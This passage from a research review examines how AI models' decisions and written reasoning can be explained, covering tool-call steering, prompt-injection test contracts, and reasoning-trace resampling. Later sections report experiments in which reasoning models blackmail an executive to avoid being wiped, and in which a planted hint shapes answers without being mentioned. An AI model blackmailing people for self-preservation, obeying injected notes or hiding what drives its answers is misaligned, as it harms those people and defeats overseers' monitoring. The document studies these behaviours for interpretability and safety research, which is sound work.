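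This is compatible with the finding about decision boundaries. An explanation that names age as the deciding factor helps predict the answer for an older patient, even if the model can't give the age at which its answer would change. The predictors here were all language models, though, so people might gain less from the same explanations.

Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and its explanation was that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle would have kept the car going straight in both versions, so it can't explain why GPT-5.2 spared the women each time.

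Some of the errors were unavoidable because the models didn't always give the same answer to the same case. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 78 per cent. The model's actual gain was 36 per cent, so most of the shortfall from 100 per cent has another cause.

### Training for better self-explanations

If ordinary training doesn't reward self-prediction, one remedy is to reward it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for written reasoning that let a second model predict their answers to altered questions. In one setting, they added a cue to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and removed it to make the altered version. On inference questions, the share of cue-driven answers that the second model detected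 from the reasoning rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Increasing reasoning effort alone had no reliable effect.

The gains were much smaller, about two points, when the altered questions were more varied and had no planted cue. On two of the four datasets, these gains came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning text. The same ambiguity could affect *Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to make a model's descriptions of its behaviour match what it does. The model can improve the match by describing itself more accurately or by changing its behaviour to fit the description.

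Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found evidence that a model trained to explain its answers can do more than repeat the explanations in its training data. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether removing a cue would change its answer, using labels based on its behaviour before training. Training shifted that behaviour slightly, so some labels became out of date. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 63 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the task. This only happened when a penalty during training kept the behaviour close to the original. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

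In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on a much wider range of behaviours. An AI agent looked for surprising responses to real users' prompts, edited the prompts, and sampled new responses to see which edits changed the behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was given a short function that returns random numbers from 2 to 11, and in 26 of 30 responses it wrongly said that the range was 2 to 9. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30 responses.

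Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on thousands of such results to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on prompts from a new source and on planted cues that the training hadn't covered. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which predicted their behaviour from the same transcripts.

That comparison suggests the training didn't give the models special access to themselves, and a further test supports this. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself. Mayne, Kang and colleagues had found a small advantage for self-explanations, which produced a gain 2 to 4 points higher than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The two results are compatible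 because those other models hadn't been trained on the behaviour they were explaining. Guo and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the absence of special access, since the labels contained no information about how the behaviour had shifted. But their tasks were narrower, and each involved a known type of cue.

Predicting the effect of a given edit is also easier than finding an edit that would change the answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations instead. These explanations helped weak models predict the trained model's behaviour on new cases, but misled strong models with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

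## Can one decision by an agent be explained like a classification?

An agent's run can last for dozens of steps, but anyone who has the record can examine a single step. The input to that step is fixed and consists of the request, the instructions, the tool descriptions, and every action and result so far. The agent's next action is the fact, and any other action it could have taken then can be the foil. For example, we can ask why a customer-service agent answered a customer rather than looking up the order. This question has the same form as asking why a classifier chose "dentist" rather than "surgeon".

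### Scoring actions instead of labels

A label has a single logit, but an action is usually a string of several tokens. Its log-probability is the sum

log p(a | s) = Σₖ log p(tₖ | s, t₁ … tₖ₋₁),

where s is the state at the frozen step and t₁, t₂ and so on are the action's tokens. Subtracting the foil's sum from the fact's gives the log of the odds between the two actions, and we can measure how an edit or a masked word changes it. Longer strings tend to have lower probabilities, but this matters little if we compare the same two strings before and after a change.

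If the two strings begin with the same tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel. The foil therefore determines which part of the decision we explain. A search for flights and a search for hotels both begin with the name of the search tool, so the contrast between them depends only on what follows. A search and a plain-text reply differ starting at the first token, so no terms cancel.

Different strings can also carry out the same action, which doesn't happen with a fixed list of labels. Suppose an agent's next command is "rm notes.txt" with probability 0.25, "rm ./notes.txt" with probability 0.20, and "cat notes.txt" with probability 0.30. The most probable string is the third, which displays the file, but the agent is more likely to delete the file, by 0.45 to 0.30, because the first two commands both do that. A score for an action should therefore add up the probabilities of all the strings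 that would carry it out, but for most real tools nobody can list them all.

One solution is to give the model a list of every available action, as Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) do in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. For ordinary language models, they score each action by adding the log-probabilities of the tokens in its full name and of the token that ends the turn, then normalise over the list. The end-of-turn token matters because "go to drawer 1" is also the beginning of "go to drawer 12", just as "studente" is the beginning of "studentessa".

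The length of the context is another problem. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated customer-service runs in which the input to one step has between 5,385 and 15,690 tokens. A saliency map that long is hard to read, and erasing one mention of a fact may not change the decision if the history repeats it. Edits can also make the history inconsistent. If we change an early observation, the agent's later actions still respond to the original one, and the agent would probably never have produced such a record. We can avoid this by changing only the latest observation, or by changing the request before the agent has acted.

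### "Write" against "discuss"

Gong and colleagues instead treat all tool calls as the fact and all plain-text replies as the foil. In the models they studied, every tool call opens with the same special marker, so the first token of the output shows whether the model is calling a tool. It therefore no longer matters that the same action can be written as many different strings.

An agent's prompt contains role instructions, tool descriptions, a template for writing calls and the user's request, so it isn't obvious which part to vary. Gong and colleagues found that changing one verb was enough to change whether the model called a tool. Their main prompts offer a tool that writes files. One version asks the model to write, save, add, build or complete a function, and its partner asks the model to discuss, explore, inspect, review or study the same function. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that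 they ran without written reasoning, called the tool when given the first version and replied in text when given the second.

Gong and colleagues collected 500 such pairs for each of seven models, 300 to find the mechanism and 200 to test it. We can't use these pairs to measure how reliably the verb changes the decision, because they kept only the pairs in which it did. Qwen3-8B's call rates on a separate set of 300 tasks are more informative.

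| Request | Tool called |
|---|---|
| "Write" and similar verbs | 100.0% |
| Neutral verbs, such as "handle" and "process" | 86.7% |
| The task alone, with no verb | 32.3% |
| "Discuss" and similar verbs | 0.0% |
| "Write" and similar verbs, without the instructions, tool description and template | 0.0% |

The effect also depends on which tool is available. When the request said "review", the agent called a tool for writing files in 4 per cent of cases, but called a tool for submitting reviews in 100 per cent. So "It replied in text because you said 'review'" is a good explanation only if the agent has no tool for reviewing.

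### Is calling the tool the default?

Gong and colleagues used activation patching to locate the decision inside Qwen3-8B. At the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers, they replaced the "discuss" prompt's vector with the "write" prompt's. The model then called the tool on every held-out "discuss" prompt. They call the average difference between the two vectors the tool-call vector. Adding it to "discuss" prompts raised the call rate from 0 to 100 per cent, and subtracting it from "write" prompts lowered the rate from 100 per cent to 0.

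A plain-text reply has no token of its own to serve as the foil, so they measured only the logit of the call marker. This measure would count a change that raised every logit equally as an effect. The tool-call vector, however, changed which token ranked first, which an equal increase in every logit couldn't do.

A pair of prompts can't show whether "write" encourages the call or "discuss" prevents it, since either would produce the same difference. Gong and colleagues argue that the difference comes mostly from "discuss" preventing the call. On the held-out tasks, the average probability of the call marker was 0.85 with neutral verbs and 0.004 with "discuss" and similar verbs. The model's default of making the call seems to come from the template for writing calls. With only the template left in the instructions, the probability was nearly 1 for both kinds of request. Without the template,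 it was nearly 0. The tool description makes the model more sensitive to the request. Without the description, the probability was 0.41 for the "discuss" prompts.

They found further evidence by breaking down the layers just before the patched point into features, which are directions that tend to respond to recognisable kinds of text. Features that were more active on "discuss" prompts accounted for about twice as much of the difference as those more active on "write" prompts. Switching off five of the strongest suppressing features raised the call rate on one set of "discuss" prompts from 3 to 25.5 per cent, while switching off random features gave a rate of 2.5 per cent. However, switching off those five closed only 9 per cent of the internal gap between the two kinds of prompt.

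If this account is right, a saliency map that highlights "write" as the reason for a call is misleading. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, the explanation for a call rather than a reply would be the default and the absence of anything like "discuss".

However, the case for a default depends on which request we take as the baseline. "Use", "process" and "handle" are mild instructions to act, so they aren't entirely neutral. With no verb, the model called the tool only 32 per cent of the time. From that baseline, "write" raises the call rate by 68 points and "discuss" lowers it by 32.

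Gong and colleagues then applied each model's vector at single steps of the customer-service runs. The table shows how often subtracting it stopped a call and how often adding it caused one. The last column is the contribution of features more active on "discuss" prompts divided by that of features more active on "write" prompts.

| Model | Calls stopped | Calls caused | "Discuss" features relative to "write" features |
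|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% | 3.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% | 2.41 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% | 1.30 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 92.0% | 1.61 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 45.0% | 2.11 |

Random vectors of the same size stopped at most 17 per cent of calls and caused none. So the pairs identified something that affects decisions in much longer contexts, although the pairs for two of the models already came from customer-service conversations. The effect is uneven and concerns only the first token. Gong and colleagues did not test whether the calls they caused used a suitable tool or sensible arguments.

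### Do models represent the need for a tool?

Whether a task requires a tool is a separate question from whether the request sounds like an instruction to act. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for information about tool need in models that had not yet written anything. Their benchmark, When2Tool, includes sums ranging from 20 + 20 to numbers in the trillions, and questions ranging from the capital of France to invented facts that no model could have learned. They made each model answer without tools and counted a task as needing a tool if the model failed, so the same task could need a tool for one model but not for another.

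Sun and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict this need from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. On 2,250 new tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six Qwen3 and Llama models. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random task that needs a tool higher than one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.83 to 0.96 when easy, medium and hard tasks were tested separately, so the classifier did more than tell easy tasks from hard ones.

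The models' behaviour matched the need for a tool much less well. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling it to reason first about whether it needed a tool lowered its overall accuracy from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent, because it would announce a call and then fail to write a valid one.

The evidence from Sun and colleagues supports the claim that models contain information about when they need tools. They go further and conclude that models already know this but fail to act on it. As the experiments on BERT showed, though, a classifier can find information that a model doesn't use. Sun and colleagues also used the classifier to choose a first sentence for the model's reply, such as "I need to use a tool for this question." This cut tool calls by 38 per cent and accuracy by only 1.7 points, which shows that the information is useful to someone who reads it out, but not that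 it influences the model's ordinary decisions.

The tool-call vector has the opposite limitation. Changing it changes the decision, but the pairs used to build it varied the wording of the request, not whether the task needed a tool. So even when a task needs a tool, that may not be why the agent called one rather than answering directly.

### Reading the state and choosing the action

An agent may choose the wrong action because it misread the state, or it may read the state correctly and still choose badly. Li and colleagues tried to separate these two causes, mainly in what developers call System One models. These models choose from a list of options in one pass and write no text, so there is no reasoning to inspect. The study compares 17 fast systems, three of them ordinary language models that score the options, with the reasoning model GPT-6.1.

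The test covered 19,663 states from household simulations, text games, customer service and other settings. For each state, systems had to choose the next action and, in separate questions, give facts such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was holding. The six most accurate systems answered every factual question correctly in 73 to 85 per cent of the states where they chose the wrong action.

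This overstates the problem for GPT-6.1, the strongest model, because some gold labels were too strict. Li and colleagues computed the best plans exactly and found that, of the model's apparent errors after correct reading, 34 per cent in the household simulation and 96 per cent in one of the text games were optimal actions.

They also edited the last observation to test whether decisions depend on the relevant facts. In the household simulation, a relevant edit changes the location of an object the agent has seen, so the right action changes. In customer service, it changes one field of a record so that the policy requires a different tool call. Irrelevant edits don't change the right action. The table shows how often five of the systems changed their action after a relevant edit.

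| System | Household simulation | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Clef-27B | 91–96% | 22% |
| Eikos-27B | 84% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79% | 57% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 64% | 41% |
| Torchcast-27B | 59% | 40% |

Most systems kept the same household decision after about 90 per cent or more of the irrelevant edits. OpenAI Decisions changed its choice after 20 per cent of them, so instability may account for part of its 64 per cent. A changed action can also be wrong, so all the sensitivity figures are upper limits on how often the systems changed their decisions correctly.

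The customer-service column is stronger evidence that a system can read a field correctly without acting on it. The five systems correctly answered all or nearly all the factual questions about the edited records, yet most of them usually made the same call as before the edit. Failure to read the edited field can't explain this. However, the figures come from only 83 matched sets.

Li and colleagues also tested whether systems go wrong because they ignore the history and look only at the latest observation. With the history removed, the accuracy of JEV, a commercial System One model, fell from 87.2 to 13.7 per cent in household tasks that depend on an earlier observation, and that of Gemma 4 31B fell from 92.6 to 22.6 per cent. In a grid world where the current view mostly determines the next step, JEV's accuracy fell only from 73.3 to 70.1 per cent, and Gemma's rose from 75.5 to 79.9 per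 cent. The systems evidently use the history when the task requires it.

Correct answers to the factual questions don't prove that the agent's error lies in its choice of action, because the questions may have missed a fact that matters. Li and colleagues therefore call a set of questions sufficient only if at least one action is right in every state that has the same correct answers. They generated 1,200 states whose questions meet this requirement. Each state has four rules to apply in order, a default action, and a history that establishes which rules' conditions hold.

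| What JEV received | Right action |
|---|---|
| The history | 79.1% |
| The history, then the relevant facts | 97.4% |
| The history, then irrelevant facts | 75.1% |
| The facts alone | 100.0% |

JEV could read the facts and apply the rules, but it often failed to do both at once. It made 251 errors with the history alone. In half of them, it skipped a rule that applied and followed a later one whose condition was also true. In another 103, it acted on a true fact that no rule mentioned. Listing the relevant facts together after the history helped JEV choose correctly, even though the history already contained them, so missing facts don't explain why it chose these actions rather than the right ones.

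Other systems made different errors or very few. Gemma chose correctly from the history 99.1 per cent of the time. GPT-6.1 was right 92.8 per cent of the time, but in 60 of its 86 errors it had also wrongly answered a question about the rules' conditions.

### Is it still the same task?

In a contrast set, experts decide whether an edit changes the gold label, but an edit to an agent's situation can change the task without anyone noticing. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, describe an agent that has to pay an invoice to payee A. If someone adds a note that says to pay B, the right action is still to pay A. Replacing A with B in the trusted record gives the agent a new task. If someone disables the usual way of paying but leaves an approved alternative, the task is the same and only the plan has to change.

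They propose that researchers write a contract for each task, a program that checks every edited version before the agent runs:

1. The edited version is well formed.
2. The edit is of a kind that the test allows.
3. The facts and relations that define the task are unchanged, and so is what counts as completing it.
4. At least one approved way of completing the original task still works.

The hostile note passes all four checks, and the change of payee fails the third.

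Text similarity worked badly as an easier test of which edits to accept. Shahriyar and colleagues measured it with four embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, and set each model's threshold to accept 95 per cent of a set of harmless edits. The thresholds accepted 75 to 100 per cent of the edits that changed the task, but only 55 to 76 per cent of the valid hostile notes. Adding a note can move a text's vector further than replacing a name. Preferring the smallest change is sensible when choosing among explanations, but a small change can still produce a different task.

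This can change a study's conclusion. Under one such threshold, Mistral 7B appeared vulnerable to attack on all 64 test tasks. Adding the contract reduced that number to 26, because every apparent success on the other 38 tasks came from an edit that had changed the task. The threshold also excluded many real attacks, so the number was higher, at 48, with the contract alone.

Edits that change the task are still useful for explanation. An agent that pays the new payee after the record changes is responding correctly to the record, but paying B because of the note is an adversarial flip. We can use a contract to tell these cases apart. Changing "write" to "discuss" also changes the task, so those pairs show how models respond to different requests, and a different response is usually not a mistake.

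However, whoever writes a contract must first decide what the task is. Shahriyar and colleagues judged the same 192 edited cases under three contracts, which accepted 64, 80 and 128 of them. The strictest allowed only one route to the outcome, and the loosest deliberately left the recipient unchecked. The payee of an invoice obviously matters, but people may well disagree about what is essential to an open-ended request.

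### From one step to a whole run

If we freeze an agent at one step, we can change one thing, hold the rest constant and see whether the action changes. This supports claims about that decision in that state. In a full run, each action also affects what the agent sees next, and the final outcome may depend little on the decision we explained. Li and colleagues calculated how far each wrong action would set the agent back if it continued perfectly afterwards. In the household simulation, 86 to 90 per cent of the fast systems' errors added at most one step, but in one text game, 20 per cent of the errors that followed a misread fact made the task impossible to complete.

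When an agent runs freely, an edit to its environment may also never reach it, whereas the input at a frozen step always includes the altered text. Shahriyar and colleagues also ran agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents choose their own tools, and inserted hostile text into the environment. The text reached the agent in only 1,089 of 2,592 runs. In the other runs, the agent's normal behaviour is no evidence that it would have resisted the text.

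In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) compared whole runs. They gave coding agents reports of bugs that someone had already fixed, so the right outcome was to leave the code alone. Five models made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65 per cent of the 200 cases. In another test, the earlier fix was incomplete or wrong, so the code still needed work. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone.

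| Instruction | Bug already fixed | Bug not properly fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 88.5% | 93.6% |

The second instruction made the agent leave the code alone more often in both situations, so it looks like a clear improvement only if we read the first column by itself. Under either instruction, the agent left the code alone more often when it still needed work than when it didn't. The two columns cover different sets of bugs, so they aren't exactly comparable, but the instruction seems to have changed the agent's general tendency to leave code alone more than its ability to tell the two situations apart.

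In the runs of another model, Sonnet 4.6, Gloaguen and colleagues found two main causes of unnecessary edits. Often the agent didn't try to reproduce the bug, and sometimes it changed the code even after finding that the bug was gone. If we froze only the editing step, we could see the second mistake but would probably miss the first.

Written reasoning also complicates the frozen step. Qwen3-8B and the System One models chose their actions without writing any reasoning. When an agent does reason in writing, that text is part of its input by the time it acts, and may already name the action. A contrastive explanation may then show little more than that the agent did what it had just written.

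## Which parts of a model's written reasoning made the difference?

When an agent reasons in writing before it acts, explaining why it chose one action over another means finding out which parts of the reasoning affected the choice. Asking the model is unreliable, because models are often wrong about what would have changed their answers. The alternative is to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes.

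Deleting or rewriting one sentence of a model's reasoning can mislead us about whether that sentence affected the answer. If we keep the rest of the reasoning, later sentences may still contain the deleted idea, and if we let the model continue from the gap, it may write the idea again. In either case, the answer can stay the same even though the idea mattered. If we write a replacement sentence, it may be one the model would never have written at that point, so the model's response to it is weak evidence of how the model ordinarily reasons.

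Making the model stop early and answer doesn't work well either. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, show why with the question of how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first going to answer 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is only three digits in binary (110). In its thirteenth sentence, the model switched to converting the number to decimal, which eventually led it to 19. Forcing an answer at that point misses the sentence's effect, because the model hasn't done the calculation yet.

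### Cutting the reasoning and continuing

Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model finish its reasoning many times from the same point. To measure the importance of a sentence, they do the following:

1. They cut the reasoning just before the sentence and have the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
2. They keep the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original.
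3. They cut the reasoning just after the original sentence and again have the model continue 100 times.
4. They compare the two distributions of final answers.

Let p(a) be the share of continuations with the original sentence that end in answer *a*, and q(a) the share without it. The sentence's counterfactual importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σₐ q(a) ln[q(a) / p(a)].

Suppose the answers split 80 to 20 with the sentence and 50 to 50 without it. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

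The second step matters because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again. Suppose 60 of the 100 replacements repeat the original idea and lead to the 80–20 split, while the other 40 lead to the 50–50 split. Counting all 100 gives a 68–32 split and lowers the divergence from 0.22 to 0.04. To remove such repeats, Bogdan and colleagues discard replacements whose cosine similarity to the original is too high. This test of meaning is rough and may well treat two calculations with different results as the same sentence.

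The divergence also covers all the answers at once, so it doesn't isolate a sentence's effect on the choice between an answer and one particular foil. Suppose answers A, B and C have shares of 40, 40 and 20 per cent with a sentence, and 20, 20 and 60 per cent without it. The divergence is 0.38, but A and B are equally common in both cases, so the sentence doesn't explain why the model answered A rather than B. To measure its effect on that choice, we could use the same continuations and compare A's share of the A and B answers with and without the sentence, as Jacovi and colleagues' δ does for labels.

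### Plans and second thoughts

The main experiments used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten difficult problems from the MATH dataset that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so measuring every sentence in an average solution takes about 14,400 continuations. A language model sorted the sentences by function.

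Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps had the highest counterfactual importance. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less, although calculations made up a third of all sentences. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed a similar pattern. When Bogdan and colleagues forced immediate answers instead, calculations ranked as the most important.

These results are consistent. The calculation supplies the number, so if the model answers immediately, its answer depends on whether it has written the calculation yet. But once the model has decided to convert to decimal, it does the conversion in nearly every continuation. The calculation is therefore a cause of the answer 19, while the decision to convert better explains why the answer was 19 rather than 20.

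A low score for a calculation is still hard to interpret. Bogdan and colleagues call a sentence overdetermined when the preceding text leads the model to write nearly the same thing almost every time. Calculations were more often overdetermined than plans, so fewer of their replacements differed in meaning. With fewer than about ten replacements that differ, the estimate becomes unreliable. The final answer can be overdetermined too. If two separate arguments in the reasoning each lead to 19, replacing either one leaves the answer unchanged, and both get a score near zero.

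The method can also measure how a sentence affects later sentences. In one problem, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. It counted 187 fours and 98 eights, a difference of 89. Its remark that this seemed large raised by 0.32 the probability that it would later decide to go through each step again. Near the end it rechecked the 4s in the hundreds place, which raised the probability of its closing answer by 0.41. But the hundreds count was already correct, and the mistake was in the units, where it had counted 48 fours instead of 49. The check may therefore have made the wrong answer more likely. We can't be sure, because the method might count two closing sentences as a match even if they give different numbers.

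For comparison, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much its predictions for later sentences changed. The results correlated with the resampling scores in 19 of the 20 solutions, but only weakly (0.20 on average). The two methods should disagree somewhat, because blocking attention measures only direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

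### When a removed idea comes back

Filtering the first replacement sentence doesn't stop the removed idea from returning later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure how persistently it returns. They resample from the sentence and search the continuation for the removed content. If it reappears, they resample again from the closest match. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survives.

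They use this to define a stricter measure of importance. The formula is the same, but q(a) now covers only continuations in which nothing similar to the original sentence appears anywhere after the cut.

Macar and colleagues' main test is a scenario from earlier safety research. A model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's emails. The emails show that Kyle, the head of technology, will wipe the model at 5 pm and is having an affair. The model can act only by sending emails, so the case involves a single decision rather than a long series of actions. The researchers took 20 reasoning traces from each of four open reasoning models, all ending in blackmail, and resampled every sentence 100 times.

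Statements of self-preservation, such as saying that survival is the main goal, had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance on the stricter measure was only 0.001 to 0.003 nats, which with two outcomes is roughly a shift from 50 to 53 per cent. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had higher importance. The ordinary measure had shown little difference between sentence types.

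The planning result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the stricter measure selects continuations by what the model writes after the cut. Suppose that 60 of 100 continuations end in blackmail whether or not we replace a planning sentence, and that the model writes a new plan in exactly those 60. The ordinary measure gives zero. The stricter one keeps only the 40 continuations without a plan, none of which ends in blackmail, and gives 0.92 nats. This shows that planning and blackmail occur together in these continuations, but not that the plan caused the blackmail, because the model could have chosen blackmail before it wrote the plan.

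This problem affects the self-preservation result less, since the outcomes barely changed even when statements about self-preservation were absent throughout. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are rationalisations added after the fact, but the experiment supports the narrower claim that writing them made little difference. The emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt for every continuation, so they could have influenced the model even if it never wrote such a statement. We would have to change the emails to find out whether the threat of being wiped led to the blackmail. Macar and colleagues don't treat their result as definitive evidence about whether self-preservation occurs in these models.

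### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues also tested whether inserting text accurately measures a sentence's influence. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from a different trace by the same model. For comparison, they had the model continue from the same point many times and selected sentences it wrote that expressed the intended meaning.

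Inserted sentences from outside the trace had effects close to zero on average. The model's own resampled sentences had larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail in certain cases. The model's immediate reactions to the two sources of sentences differed less. In the blackmail scenario, it ignored 24.5 per cent of the handwritten sentences and 11.4 per cent of the resampled ones. It changed its plan after 64.7 per cent of the handwritten sentences and 67.4 per cent of the resampled ones.

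A new plan isn't necessarily better. In one trace, the model wrote that the wipe needed Kyle's passcode. After the handwritten question of whether this was the right approach, it began to consider using his affair against him. The handwritten sentences were also rather general, while a resampled one can refer to whatever the model has just written, so part of the difference between the two may come from how specific they are.

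### One agent decision with another's reasoning

A hand-written sentence can have a very large effect when the model has to act immediately after it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in a grid world. The model has to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid, reasons in writing and moves left, right, up or down. The researchers measured which move the model preferred at a given point in its reasoning by cutting the text there, forcing an answer and reading the probabilities of the four moves.

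One experiment combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move from the reasoning's original decision an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning was included. It gave the move from the prompt's original decision only 0.13 to 0.17.

The transplanted text clearly influenced the agent's choice, but it is less clear which part of the text did. Most of the reasoning before the preferred move settles describes the grid, so the transplanted text presumably gave the agent a false position, and the agent may have chosen a sensible move for that position. The effect is also surprisingly strong for text from the first tenth of a trace, where the average probability of the eventual move was only 0.35 with the matching prompt. The pairs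 may therefore not be typical.

In a second experiment, Okcu and colleagues added a sentence at each of 240 points in the reasoning, in which the model seems to recheck the grid and conclude that its second choice is correct. The table covers the 201 cases in which this second choice differed from the model's eventual move.

| Probability of the eventual move before the edit | Switched to the suggested move |
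|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of cases, so most of the effect came from the suggestion itself.

Okcu and colleagues conclude that the text has less influence once the model strongly prefers a move. But the model would switch moves less often in those cases even if every sentence had the same influence. Suppose the suggestion always shifts the log-odds between the two moves by 4. It would reverse a preference of 0.70 against 0.30 (log-odds of 0.8), but not one of 0.99 against 0.005 (log-odds of 5.3). Comparing the log-odds before and after the edit would show whether the influence gets weaker. Strong preferences also tend to come late in the reasoning, and the relation between preference and switching was much weaker after Okcu and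 colleagues controlled for position.

The high switch rates are compatible with the small effects Macar and colleagues found. Their models could continue reasoning after the inserted sentence and return to the original plan, while gpt-oss-20b had to choose immediately. A forced choice measures what the model would do if it stopped reasoning there, which may differ from what it would do after finishing. Even when gpt-oss-20b gave the eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preference changed again in 9 per cent of cases.

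### Editing the state an agent has written down

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, separate an agent's written description of its situation from the rest of its reasoning. Their agent must archive unlocked log files and never touch locked ones. A background job occasionally switches a file between locked and unlocked. The agent learns which file has changed but not whether it is now locked, so it has to work this out from the history.

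The experiments used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Without written reasoning, 22.8 per cent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With reasoning, about 2 per cent did. Replacing the reasoning with the same number of dots gave no such benefit, so the content of the reasoning matters.

To test whether an agent follows its written reasoning or the history in its prompt, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked. Each model reasoned separately about both versions. Using the reasoning it wrote for each version, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when it was unlocked and in none when it was locked. When given the locked history with the reasoning it wrote for the unlocked one, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way. The file was still marked as locked in the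 prompt, but this rarely affected the final choice.

The next experiment left the reasoning in place and changed only its explicit statements about the lock, for example from "locked" to "unlocked". These edits changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair. In one case, the agent left alpha.log alone although the edited text listed it as unlocked. A later line still contained an instruction not to touch it, and another listed report.txt as the only unlocked file.

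The written lock value does have some influence. In the locked version, the edit raised the log-probability of Qwen3-8B's command to move the file by 4.2, or 28 per cent of the effect of swapping the whole reasoning. But the command had been so improbable that the choice didn't change. The edit also missed some statements, such as those referring to the file as "it" or listing several files together. Within a single trace, the decision was overdetermined, because the conclusions and the plan still supported the original action.

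The edit was made after the model had written its plan, so it can't show how the lock value shaped that plan. We could test this by resampling, which would mean cutting the reasoning right after the edited statement, letting the model continue and checking whether it makes a different plan.

The swap had less effect when a lock had changed after the first message. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it had its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved the file in either version, and swapping the reasoning changed little. So how closely an agent follows its reasoning depends on the model and the situation.

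Text from earlier steps can also affect a later action if it stays in the prompt. Mouseli and Moayedi studied cases in which the background job locked a file after the agent had correctly noted that it was unlocked. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases when its old notes were still in the prompt, but in only 10 when they weren't. The outdated note apparently caused some of these mistakes. When the model had its old notes but also reasoned again, it still made the mistake in 21 cases.

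### What the reasoning leaves out

These experiments show that written reasoning can influence an action, but the text may not record everything that led to it. This matters for monitorability, which is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can tell what the model will do and why. Mouseli and Moayedi consider the reasoning relevant to monitoring because their agents' actions depended on it, although they didn't test a monitor.

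Macar and colleagues studied an influence that a model's written reasoning never mentions. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they took one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first part of the trace and had it continue 100 times.

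The model chose the hinted answer more often as it received more of the trace. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider.

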